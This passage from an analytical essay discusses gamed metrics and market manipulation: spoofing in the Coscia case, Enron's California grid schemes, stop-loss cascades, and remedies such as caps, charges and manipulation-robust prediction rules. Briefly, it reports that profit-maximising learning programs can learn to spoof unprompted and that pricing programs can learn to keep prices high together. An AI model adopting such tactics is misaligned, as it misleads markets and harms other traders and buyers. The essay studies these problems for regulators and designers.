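| Open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

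Coscia objected that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders anyway. But a compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. Coscia used two sizes with very different rates.

The design of the programs was even stronger evidence. Jeremiah Park, who wrote them, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted other traders' algorithms to react, so the large orders would have been pointless if those algorithms had stopped responding. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, as soon as someone filled part of them, or once the small order was complete. Someone who wanted to sell 184 contracts would have no reason to withdraw the offer because a buyer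 had appeared or because he had just bought five.

Honest traders also place orders they may cancel. With a "fill-or-kill" order, for example, the trader cancels unless someone fills the whole order at once. Ripple distinguishes these traders, who want the trade if the right conditions arise, from Coscia, who never wanted his large orders filled.

### When the trades are real

In momentum ignition, a trader moves the price with real purchases or sales, hoping that others will mistake the movement for a trend. Suppose every 100 units bought raise the price by $1 and every 100 sold lower it by $1. A trader buys 100 units as the price climbs from $50 to $51, paying $50.50 on average. Programs that follow trends then buy 200 units and lift the price to $53. The trader sells the 100 units at an average of $52.50 and gains $200. When the programs sell, the price falls back to $50 and they lose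 $200. If nobody had followed, the trader would have broken even before fees.

Manheim classifies momentum ignition as adversarial optimization, because the market really changes and the victims misinterpret the change. He classifies spoofing as input spoofing, because the orders are "false evidence". His terms overlap a little, since he also calls the spoofer's plan a "momentum ignition" strategy.

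Coscia's defence shows how little can separate hard trading from manipulation. He argued that his orders were real because others could accept them, and sometimes did. The court replied that he confused illusory orders with an illusion of market movement. The orders were genuine offers, but they gave a false impression that he wanted to trade. A momentum trader, by contrast, does want to buy, at least for a minute, and its followers wrongly assume there is a lasting reason for the buying.

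The spoofing ban doesn't apply to the momentum trader, who never planned to cancel any orders, so officials have to rely on other rules against manipulation.

Genuine trades can be manipulative. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity, investigated the energy company Enron and others after prices soared in California in 2000 and 2001. According to FERC's *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), Enron manipulated thinly traded physical markets to profit in financial ones, and those profits let it absorb losses on the physical trades. The investigators rejected an allegation that another company, Williams, had cornered California's natural gas market. Williams had a small share of the market and had bought gas in proportion to its needs. When trades are genuine, comparing them with the party's needs is a useful check for manipulation.

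### Enron and the California grid

California's grid operator had to get enough power to each place without overloading the lines. It relied on schedules in which companies stated how much power they would supply, where it would go and how much their customers would use. It paid companies to relieve congested lines. It capped prices in its real-time market but would pay more than the cap for imports when supplies ran short. Companies knew these rules and could plan around them.

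In an order to dozens of companies and public bodies, FERC (2003) described which practices broke the market's rules and told the accused to answer the charges. Several had nicknames:

| Practice | How it made money | FERC's view |
|---|---|---|
| False import ("Ricochet") | Selling California power as imports, above the cap | Violation |
| "Death Star" | Taking congestion payments for power scheduled in a circle | Violation |
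| "Load Shift" | Creating false congestion, then taking payment for relieving it | Violation |
| "Wheel Out" | Taking congestion payments on a line known to be out of service | Violation |
| Paper trading | Selling reserve capacity the company didn't have, then buying it back cheaper | Violation |
| "Fat Boy" | Overstating demand so that all of a company's power could run | Violation, but no forfeiture |
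| Real exports | Buying capped power and selling it at higher prices in other states | Lawful |
| Reserve arbitrage | Selling available reserve capacity, then buying it back cheaper | Lawful |

In a false import, a company might buy power in California for $200, pay a firm outside the state $5 to pretend to take it and send it back, and then sell it to the grid operator for $400. A company that actually exported the power could profit from the same gap between capped and uncapped prices, and FERC considered that legitimate even though it left less power for California.

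Load Shift is the clearest case of a company using the operator's procedure against the operator. The company overstated demand in one zone and understated it in another, so the lines between them appeared congested. It then corrected the schedules and collected a payment for relieving the apparent congestion it had created. The metric was scheduled congestion, which the company could raise and lower without affecting the goal of moving power safely.

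Manheim's example of Enron legally timing maintenance to move prices doesn't fit these findings well. The violations in FERC's order mostly involved false schedules and false claims about what companies were supplying, not maintenance. The closest match is Wheel Out, where companies exploited a line that was already out of service. The order doesn't rule out strategic maintenance, because FERC was still investigating whether companies had withheld power from their plants. Manheim's only source is a *Los Angeles Times* article from May 2002, about ten months before FERC's staff published their final report, but he is right that a company can plan around a pricing procedure it knows.

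The claim that sellers acted legally is harder to defend. The market's rules prohibited gaming, defined partly as "taking unfair advantage of the rules and procedures" at the expense of efficiency and consumers. The definition mentioned taking undue advantage of facility outages, so strategic maintenance could have been a violation too. Enron and other sellers objected that the rules were too vague to give fair notice, and FERC replied that the rules had been in force since 1998. According to Justia's *MPS Merchant Serv. v. FERC* (2016), a federal appeals court later upheld FERC's reading in a case against three sellers other than Enron and agreed that the rules had given them sufficient notice. FERC (2020) reports that its staff recommended making Enron forfeit more than $1.6 billion, all its profits in the Western states from 1997 through 2003.

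FERC treated Fat Boy more leniently. California's three big utilities had been understating their customers' demand to push down the day-ahead price, so the grid operator had to find more power at the last minute. Other companies responded with Fat Boy, overstating demand so that more of their generation would be running when the shortage came. FERC found that both sides had broken the rules by submitting false schedules. But the utilities had made no profits to forfeit, and the overstated schedules had helped keep the grid reliable, often with the operator's encouragement.

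### A tactic nobody programmed

Park could testify about what Coscia had asked him to build. A firm might instead tell a learning program to maximise profit and let it experiment with orders. David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022) showed that a program with only this goal may end up spoofing, according to Warlick, a student who extended the work. The program's fill rates might look just like Coscia's, but nobody would have asked for a decoy or written a rule for cancelling the large orders.

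This is a bigger problem for spoofing law than for the rules of California's power market. Investigators can check whether electricity left the state, and whether an import is false doesn't depend on who or what scheduled it. But an order that someone can accept is misleading only if the trader intends it to go unfilled. If nobody at the firm has that intention, it is unclear what the order misrepresents.

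Prosecutors might overcome this problem by looking at what the firm did later. If its staff noticed that the program filled its small orders and cancelled nearly all its large ones, and they left it running, prosecutors could argue that the firm now intended the cancellations. But staff who never looked might only be reckless, which the CFTC's guidance treats as insufficient.

*Agentic AI and securities law* (Davis Polk, 2026) quotes Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm, who says manipulation law has always assumed "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". Hall thinks AI agents threaten that assumption "in a particularly direct way".

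European regulators have focused on holding firms responsible for their programs. In *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the Dutch financial markets authority (AFM) holds that firms remain fully accountable for self-learning models, however complex. The AFM also told firms to focus on AI in this year's self-assessments, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026). The EU's markets authority, ESMA, issued a non-binding briefing for national supervisors in February 2026. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. These measures make it harder for a firm to blame its software, but they don't settle whether a tactic the software learned counts as manipulation.

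### Intent, effects and innocent parties

Officials could avoid the problem by judging conduct by its effects. California's rules came close to this by banning "anomalous market behavior", which included "behavior leading to unusual or unexplained market outcomes". A learning program can break such a rule as easily as a person can. But a standard based only on harm could also prohibit the real exports, which took power out of a state that was short of it, and would not cover a spoofer whose decoy orders fooled nobody.

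Dropping the intent requirement works better when lawmakers can define the forbidden act precisely. The 2010 law that banned spoofing also forbids traders to "violate" bids or offers, for example by paying more than the lowest available price, which an investigator can check by comparing two prices. In *Deterring Disruption*, Kluchenek (2013) says that violating bids or offers appears to be a strict liability offence, meaning that the trader's state of mind is irrelevant.

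Neither an intent standard nor an effects standard works well when many innocent parties cause a failure together. Suppose ten funds each have a stop-loss order, a standing instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level. Each order is for 100 contracts at $95, but the market can absorb only 500 at that price before it crashes. Bad news takes the price to $95, all ten orders go off, and the price collapses. Nobody intended this, and Ripple specifically mentions stop-loss orders as legitimate, so there would be no violation under an intent standard.

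Under an effects standard, it is hard to decide whom to blame. If any one fund had not sold, the other nine would still have put 900 contracts up for sale, enough to cause the crash. If officials instead judge the combined effect, all ten funds have broken the rule because of a total that none of them could see.

The CFTC uses recklessness as a middle standard for the period when an exchange sets its closing price. A large effect on that price isn't a violation by itself, but a trader must not show reckless disregard for orderly trading. This standard could apply to a fund that knew about the other nine orders and added its own anyway. The CFTC also recommends that traders assess market conditions before placing an order. The exchange operator CME objected that this is impractical when trading takes milliseconds. Even with more time, the ten funds could not have learned the total from market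 conditions if the stop-loss orders were hidden.

The AFM recognises the same gap. It warns that firms' models can interact to produce outcomes no firm could foresee or control, even when every firm follows sound practices, and it asks whether supervisors need further powers to act when this disrupts a market. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that studying each algorithm in isolation isn't enough, because learning programs adapt to the other programs around them.

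## Choosing a remedy

The ten funds whose stop-loss orders crashed the market broke no rule about intent, but the exchange could still prevent the next crash. It could show every fund how many contracts are already set to sell at $95, or refuse further orders at that price once there are 500. But if the exchange showed the total, a trader who profits from crashes could see when to push the price down. The right remedy therefore depends on the diagnosis, and the wrong one can do more damage than doing nothing.

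### Parties who could not see each other

Sharing information is the easiest remedy when each party would have stopped if it had known what the others were doing. In the threshold model, the goal's value becomes the negative of the parties' total once that total passes 100, so six parties that add 20 each bring it to −120. If someone publishes a running total, the sixth party sees that it has already reached 100 and stops, so the goal stays at +100.

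This works only if the total is up to date. Suppose the limit is 100, the published figure is 80, and three parties read it before it changes. Each sees room for its own 20 units, and together they bring the total to 140. If as many as *k* parties can act on the same reading, and each adds up to *q*, they are sure to stay within the limit only if they all stop adding once the reading is above 100 − *kq*. With three parties adding 20 each, that threshold is 40, so a slow display can leave more than half the capacity unused. A booking system avoids this because each booking reduces the room that the next party sees.

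A cap works even if nobody reads anything. The e-mail marketplace could limit each of its two sellers to five messages a week. But the operator has to know how many parties there are, and any unused part of a fixed share is wasted. The operator should also set the shares by a rule that the parties can't influence. If next year's share depends on this year's use, each party has a reason to use more than it needs, and the cap creates a new rivalry.

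The exact threshold is often unknown, so it is worth leaving a margin. Suppose it is equally likely to be 90, 100 or 110. A total of 90 is always safe and yields 90. A total of 100 yields +100 two times in three and −100 otherwise, or about 33 on average. A total of 110 yields about −37 on average. Aiming for the middle estimate therefore yields nearly two-thirds less, on average, than a total of 90.

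### Asking each party to optimize less

Another approach is to limit how hard each party optimizes. A "satisficing" program accepts any option that is good enough. A "quantilizer" picks at random from the options that score near the top. Manheim judges that such limits can help prevent accidental overoptimization and can stop a program from exploiting others, but don't defend against exploiters or failures that arise from interaction.

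The threshold case supports most of this. Suppose each of the six parties adds a random amount between 15 and 20 instead of always adding 20. Their total averages 105 and passes 100 about 92% of the time. If each adds only 16, the total is a safe 96, but a seventh party adding 16 brings it to 112. A limit of 16 is therefore safe only for six parties or fewer, and a party that can't see the others can't know how many there are. Individual restraint is a good remedy when one party would go too far alone, but it is unreliable against a joint failure, even when every party is innocent.

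Suppose five parties are honest and the sixth profits from a collapse. If the honest parties add 20 units each, the sixth can cause the collapse by adding 1. If they add 16 each, it must add 21. So restraint doesn't stop the exploiter, as Manheim says, but it makes the attack harder, which is sometimes enough protection.

### Parties who know and carry on

More information won't stop the ten fishing fleets from adding boats. Each extra boat earns its owner 10 and reduces the owner's future catches by only 2, while the other nine fleets together lose 18.

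A charge of 18 per boat makes the owner bear the whole cost. The boat then brings the owner 10 − 2 − 18, or −10, which is also its net value to all the fleets together. An unusually productive boat that earned 25 would still be worth adding, for its owner and for the group, and a ban on new boats would prevent that gain.

But to set the right charge, the regulator has to know how much harm a boat does. If the charge is only 6, the owner still gains 2 from adding a boat, so all ten fleets add boats. If the fish stock collapses beyond some number of boats, a quota is safer because it fixes the number whatever a boat earns.

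The fleets could also agree among themselves not to add boats. Each would then gain 8 by cheating, so the agreement needs inspections and a penalty. If inspectors catch half the violations, the fine has to be more than 16.

Manheim warns that parties can also exploit coordination mechanisms, and that designers can only sometimes prevent this. If the regulator bases quotas on past catches, for example, fleets that see the quota coming will fish harder to get a larger one. Past catches are then a new metric, and the regulator has to ask the same questions about it.

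### Rivalry that the score created

When parties damage one another because they are ranked, the obvious remedy is to score each one on its own work. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's model, a prize gap of 96 led each agent to put in 28 units of effort, but sabotage cut each agent's output to 12. If the employer instead paid 0.8 for each unit an agent produced, each agent would still put in 28, because an extra unit of effort would earn an agent as much as under the prize scheme. Sabotage would earn agents nothing, so each would produce 28 units.

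In a laboratory experiment with real people, equal pay halved the sabotage but also cut effort by about a third. In the envelope experiment, a tournament produced less work of good quality than a piece rate when rivals helped to set the scores, but more when only the supervisor set them. Taking the scoring away from rivals therefore worked better than abolishing the ranking, which suggests trying it first. If the organiser can't stop rivals from interfering with one another, absolute scoring is the next choice.

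Absolute scoring doesn't help the two e-mail sellers, because each was already counting only its own clicks. It is also impossible when the parties are dividing a fixed amount, such as nights on a telescope. In that case, the organiser can cap what each party spends on competing, so that equal rivals get the same shares as before with less waste.

### Why gaming is different from noise

Exploitation calls for a different kind of repair, because the exploiter will react to it. One option is to rely less on whatever the exploiter can manipulate. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) use a simple model to show how much less to rely on it.

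Each applicant has a true quality and a gaming ability, which are unrelated and both have a variance of 1. A decision-maker multiplies each applicant's report by a weight *w* to estimate quality. Applicants inflate their reports in proportion to *w* and to their gaming ability. The decision-maker can cancel the average inflation by subtracting a constant, so only the differences between applicants do harm. The average squared error is then:

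error = (1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴

The first term is the error from ignoring good information, and the second is the error from gaming. A naive decision-maker, who studied the reports before anyone had a reason to inflate them, uses a weight of 1. The error is then 1, the same as from ignoring the reports and giving everyone the average. A decision-maker who keeps re-estimating the weight from new data can settle at 0.68, where the error is 0.317. The best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.289.

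Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 helps because gaming shrinks as the weight falls, which makes the reports more accurate. Someone who mistakes gaming for noise will stop at 0.68. At that weight, inflation adds a variance of about 0.47 to the reports. If this were ordinary measurement error, 0.68 would be exactly the right weight, and lowering it further would only lose information.

The decision-maker also has to keep the weight at 0.59. Once applicants have adjusted to it, the data will support a weight of 0.74, but raising it would bring the gaming back. Frankel and Kartik note that in a competitive market, a bank that deliberately underused credit information would put itself at a disadvantage, so the remedy may need government intervention. The banks would have a joint failure of their own, because they would together make the data worse by each using it as well as they could.

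Christopher Hennessy and Charles Goodhart, the economist behind Goodhart's law, discuss how to modify penalized regressions to account for gaming, according to Frankel and Kartik. These regressions limit the weights in a formula to keep it from fitting noise. Most of Hennessy and Goodhart's analysis covers cases where manipulation destroys no information once the statistician accounts for it properly. For instance, if every seller inflates its rating by half a star, the marketplace can subtract half a star and lose no information. Frankel and Kartik study the harder case, where some people are better at gaming than others and nobody can tell who they are.

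Methods designed to handle noise can make gaming worse. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulates a decision based on two behaviours, one of which is the better predictor but eight times easier to manipulate. LASSO, a common penalized regression that drops weak predictors, drops the behaviour that is harder to fake, because it predicts less well in data from before anyone had a reason to cheat.

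Retraining can also fail. In another of their simulations, designed to make manipulation matter a great deal, an ordinary regression had an error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 in use. After retraining, the error in use fell to about 1,500, then rose to 4,200 again, and the rule was still oscillating after 1,000 rounds. A rule that anticipated manipulation had an error of about 7.

### The experiment in Kenya

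Björkegren and colleagues also tested their method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app resembled those of lenders who set credit limits based on how people use their phones. Such lenders already have trouble with people gaming their systems. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules and then took $30,000 in a day.

The researchers first recorded how people used their phones when nothing depended on it. They then offered people payments for single, randomly chosen behaviours, such as 12 shillings (about 12 cents) for each incoming call. The responses showed how hard each behaviour was to change. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing calls were easier than incoming ones. The average length of a person's calls was very hard to change.

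Finally, they offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Some payments followed a standard LASSO rule and others a "strategy-robust" rule that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to fake. For income, the robust rule cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters but the weight on outgoing calls by only 13%. Some participants saw the formula, and others knew only which trait the app was predicting.

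The table gives the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the traits the app tried to guess.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23%. Disclosing the robust formula instead resulted in an error only 9.3% higher than that of the undisclosed standard formula. When disclosed, the robust formula had an 11% lower error than the standard one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

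The first row shows the effect of a false alarm. When nobody was gaming, the robust rule did about 2% worse, which is a small loss compared with the 11% it guards against. However, the predictors were weak, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and the researchers limited each rule to three behaviours. The participants were also accepting an open invitation to game the app for a few dollars, and someone defrauding a lender may try much harder.

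The method doesn't need a very accurate model of how people will respond. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual $4.64. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) suggest that it works by avoiding rules that are prone to manipulation, not by forecasting exactly how much manipulation will occur. Rough estimates of what is easy to fake may therefore be enough. When the researchers asked 171 people to guess how phone users would respond to payments, the manipulation costs implied by those guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, rules built on the guesses still did much better than the standard rule when the target was income, but made almost no difference when it was intelligence.

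Giving a behaviour less weight because people can manipulate it is sometimes a mistake. If the people a policymaker wants to select are also the ones who find the behaviour easiest to change, manipulation is a useful signal, and Björkegren and colleagues' method gives the behaviour more weight. Frankel and Kartik similarly find that their result can reverse if the decision-maker cares enough about gaming ability. A college might value this ability if students who prepare well for a test also prepare well for later exams.

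### Secrecy, timing and tougher learners

In Kenya, keeping the formula secret reduced the standard rule's error from $4.64 to $3.78, a bigger reduction than switching to the robust rule produced. People who didn't know the formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. But each challenge lasted only a week, and the fraudster with the SIM cards needed several months. Once someone like that has found the rule, a lender that relied on secrecy has no other protection. Data protection law may also require a lender to explain its decisions.

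A decision-maker can vary the rule instead of hiding it. Frankel and Kartik cite theoretical work in which random allocation makes decisions more accurate and reduces what people spend on manipulation. The benefit depends on how people feel about risk. In Björkegren and colleagues' model, uncertainty about the rule's weights reduces manipulation by people who dislike risk but has no effect on people who care only about their average reward.

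Changing who moves first can also help. Frankel and Kartik's decision-maker does better by committing to a weight of 0.59 than by updating the weight until it stops changing. Zrnic and colleagues found that letting the applicants move first can suit both sides, but this works only if the applicants act together. A decision-maker who faces thousands of unconnected applicants should therefore commit to a rule.

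Slower fare increases could have discouraged the ride-share drivers who logged off together to force up fares. Suppose a driver earns $20 an hour, and a surge brings in an extra $10. If fares react after six minutes, the driver gives up $2 to gain $10. If they react after 36 minutes, the driver gives up $12 and loses money overall. But when a storm keeps drivers at home, the same delay makes passengers wait half an hour longer for higher fares to bring drivers out. A platform should slow its fare increases only if it has good evidence that drivers are exploiting them.

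When the victim is a learning program, its owner can replace it with one that has no swap regret. In the long run, this keeps a planner from getting more than its leader's value, which is the most it could get by committing to a strategy first. But the replacement does not protect against ordinary commitment, and in some games a planner can lead it more quickly than the original program.

When sellers have learned to keep prices high together, the remedy is nearly the opposite of the one for innocent overload. Publishing every seller's price helps each one spot and punish undercutting. Hiding past prices may therefore make it harder to keep prices high, though pricing programs with no memory of past prices can sometimes do so too. Separating programs that trained together is another option.

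### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose a shared computer system collapses if its load exceeds 100 units. Its value to honest users equals the load if it stays up, and the negative of the load if it collapses. Together, the users want to add 50, 70, 90 or 120 units, each on a quarter of days. If nobody can see the total, they add everything they want, and the system collapses on the 120-unit days. Its average value is (50 + 70 + 90 − 120)/4, or 22.5. If the operator publishes how much capacity remains, the users stop at 100 on those days, and the average rises to 77.5.

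The next case adds an exploiter who has bet on a collapse. The exploiter wins 100 if the system fails, pays 4 for each unit of load it adds, and acts after everyone else. While the total is hidden, it has to guess the load. Adding 11 units would cause a collapse when the load is 90, which happens only one day in four, so the exploiter would win 25 more on average but pay 44. Larger additions are even worse value. The exploiter therefore adds no load, and the honest users still average 22.5.

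If the operator publishes the headroom, the exploiter can wait for busy days. When the load is 90, it adds 11 units for 44 and wins 100. On the busiest days, the honest users stop at 100, so the exploiter brings the system down by adding one unit for 4. The system now collapses on half of all days, and its average value is −20.5.

| Average value to honest users | Total hidden | Headroom published, users stop at 100 | Headroom published, users stop at 75 |
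|---|---|---|---|
| No exploiter | 22.5 | 77.5 | 67.5 |
| One exploiter | 22.5 | −20.5 | 67.5 |

An operator who publishes the headroom without noticing the exploiter loses 43 a day compared with keeping it secret. The reverse mistake is worse here, since an operator who blames a collapse on sabotage and hides the total loses 55 a day if everyone was honest, because the users go back to overloading the system by accident. The next collapse may then look like more sabotage. If these were the only two choices, the operator should publish unless the chance of an exploiter was above 56%.

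The last column is a better choice than secrecy in both cases. If the honest users stop at 75, an attacker needs 26 more units to cause a collapse, and would spend 104 to win 100. This margin costs 10 a day if there is no attacker, so it is worth having once the chance of an attacker is above about 10%. Setting the margin requires knowing how much an attacker could win. If a collapse paid 300, the honest users would have to stop at 25.

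Suspicion has also been harmful in experiments. In *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers could base their decisions on the prices in a market that might contain manipulators. They relied too little on the prices when manipulators were present. Even when nobody was manipulating the market, suspicion made them trust it less and choose worse policies.

### Does the distinction matter?

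There is a good case that sorting the parties is unnecessary, because a metric goes wrong by leaving something out, whoever is optimizing it. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how this happens with only one party. Suppose happiness and beauty matter equally, resources are limited, and the world starts with 3 units of each. Someone who can measure only happiness pushes it as high as resources allow, to about 4.25, and beauty falls to zero. The metric rises, but total value falls from 6 to about 4.25. More generally, in a model where improving anything uses up resources, maximizing the metric drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level.

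On this view, the remedy is to fix the metric or limit the damage, and intent is a distraction. Neth considers changing the metric over time, using several metrics at once, and stopping when things get worse. Each could help whether the optimizer is honest or dishonest. The online marketplace could replace volunteered ratings with its own survey of randomly chosen buyers. That would correct the rating of a seller who asks only pleased customers for reviews, and of one whose unhappy customers happen not to leave any.

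A hard limit has the same advantage. If the computer system refused any load beyond 100, its average value would be 77.5 with or without the exploiter. Making a collapse less severe also helps. Manheim suggests building systems that fail gracefully when someone exploits them. A system that slowed down instead of crashing would protect honest users from their own mistakes and give an attacker less to gain.

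The argument holds when someone can measure the harmful quantity directly, enforce a limit on everyone and set that limit without knowing what the parties want. For example, a regulator who can cap the load at 100 doesn't need to find out what each party intended. In an emergency, imposing a limit is also the right first step.

Many remedies don't meet these conditions, and some help in one case but do harm in another. Publishing the headroom added 55 a day when everyone was honest but took away 43 when one party wasn't. Fares that adjust faster bring out drivers in a storm but also reward drivers who create a shortage on purpose. Secrecy frustrated people trying to game the app in Kenya, but the ten funds crashed the market because their orders were hidden. In each case, a person who knew only that the metric had failed would not know whether to apply the remedy or do the opposite.

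Even when the remedy is a hard limit, the operator may need to diagnose whether the parties are adversaries. If booking capacity on the computer system were free, a firm that gained from shutting out its rivals could book all 100 units and use none. The operator would have to charge for bookings or cancel unused ones, which would be unnecessary if all users were honest. A party can also open several accounts to get several quotas.

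Better metrics have a similar problem, because people choose a metric when the real goal is hard to measure. Neth accepts that several metrics together can still miss something important. Stopping when things get worse requires knowing that they are getting worse, and why. Neth notes that the optimizer may be doing good while adversaries make things worse overall, in which case stopping it would remove the one helpful influence.

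*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* treats the gap as a property of the metric, but it also separates problems that need different fixes. It divides the complaint that automated research systems lack "taste" into a failure to propose good ideas and a failure to score them accurately. Distinguishing between parties is useful for the same reason. Intent doesn't explain why a metric had a gap, but how a party reacts to a repair decides whether the repair works.

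### From findings to a first remedy

The table lists what to try first and the most likely way for it to go wrong.

| Finding | First remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One party would have caused the failure alone | Change that party's metric, or limit how far it can push | Other parties take up the slack |
| The parties would have stopped if they had seen the total | Publish an up-to-date total, or cap each party's use | An exploiter learns when to push |
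| Each party would carry on even if it knew everything | A charge equal to the harm to others, or a quota if there is a threshold | Parties game the charge or quota |
| Ranked parties damage one another | Stop rivals from affecting each other's scores, then consider absolute scoring | Less effort |
| One party profits by distorting another's metric | Put less weight on what it can change, and commit to the new rule | Losing useful information if nobody was gaming |
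| One party profits from the timing of another's response | Slow the response, or commit to a fixed rule | Slower reaction to real changes |
| One party exploits how a program learns | Use a learner with no swap regret | The new learner may be quicker to lead |
| Sellers keep prices high together | Limit what they can see of each other's prices, and separate programs that trained together | Buyers also find it harder to compare prices |

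Several rows can apply at once, as they did in California's power market. It makes sense to deal first with the party whose behaviour would defeat the other remedies. For example, publishing a total is much safer once nobody can profit from a collapse.

If the diagnosis is still uncertain, a sensible default is a temporary limit on the total that applies to everyone. The limit should be far enough below the suspected threshold that any party pushing the total over the threshold would lose more than it could gain. The operator can tell the parties how much room they have, so that honest ones can plan, and should log who adds what and when. Raising the limit a little at a time then helps with the diagnosis, because honest parties will use the extra room when they need it, whereas an exploiter will tend to appear only when the system is close to collapse.
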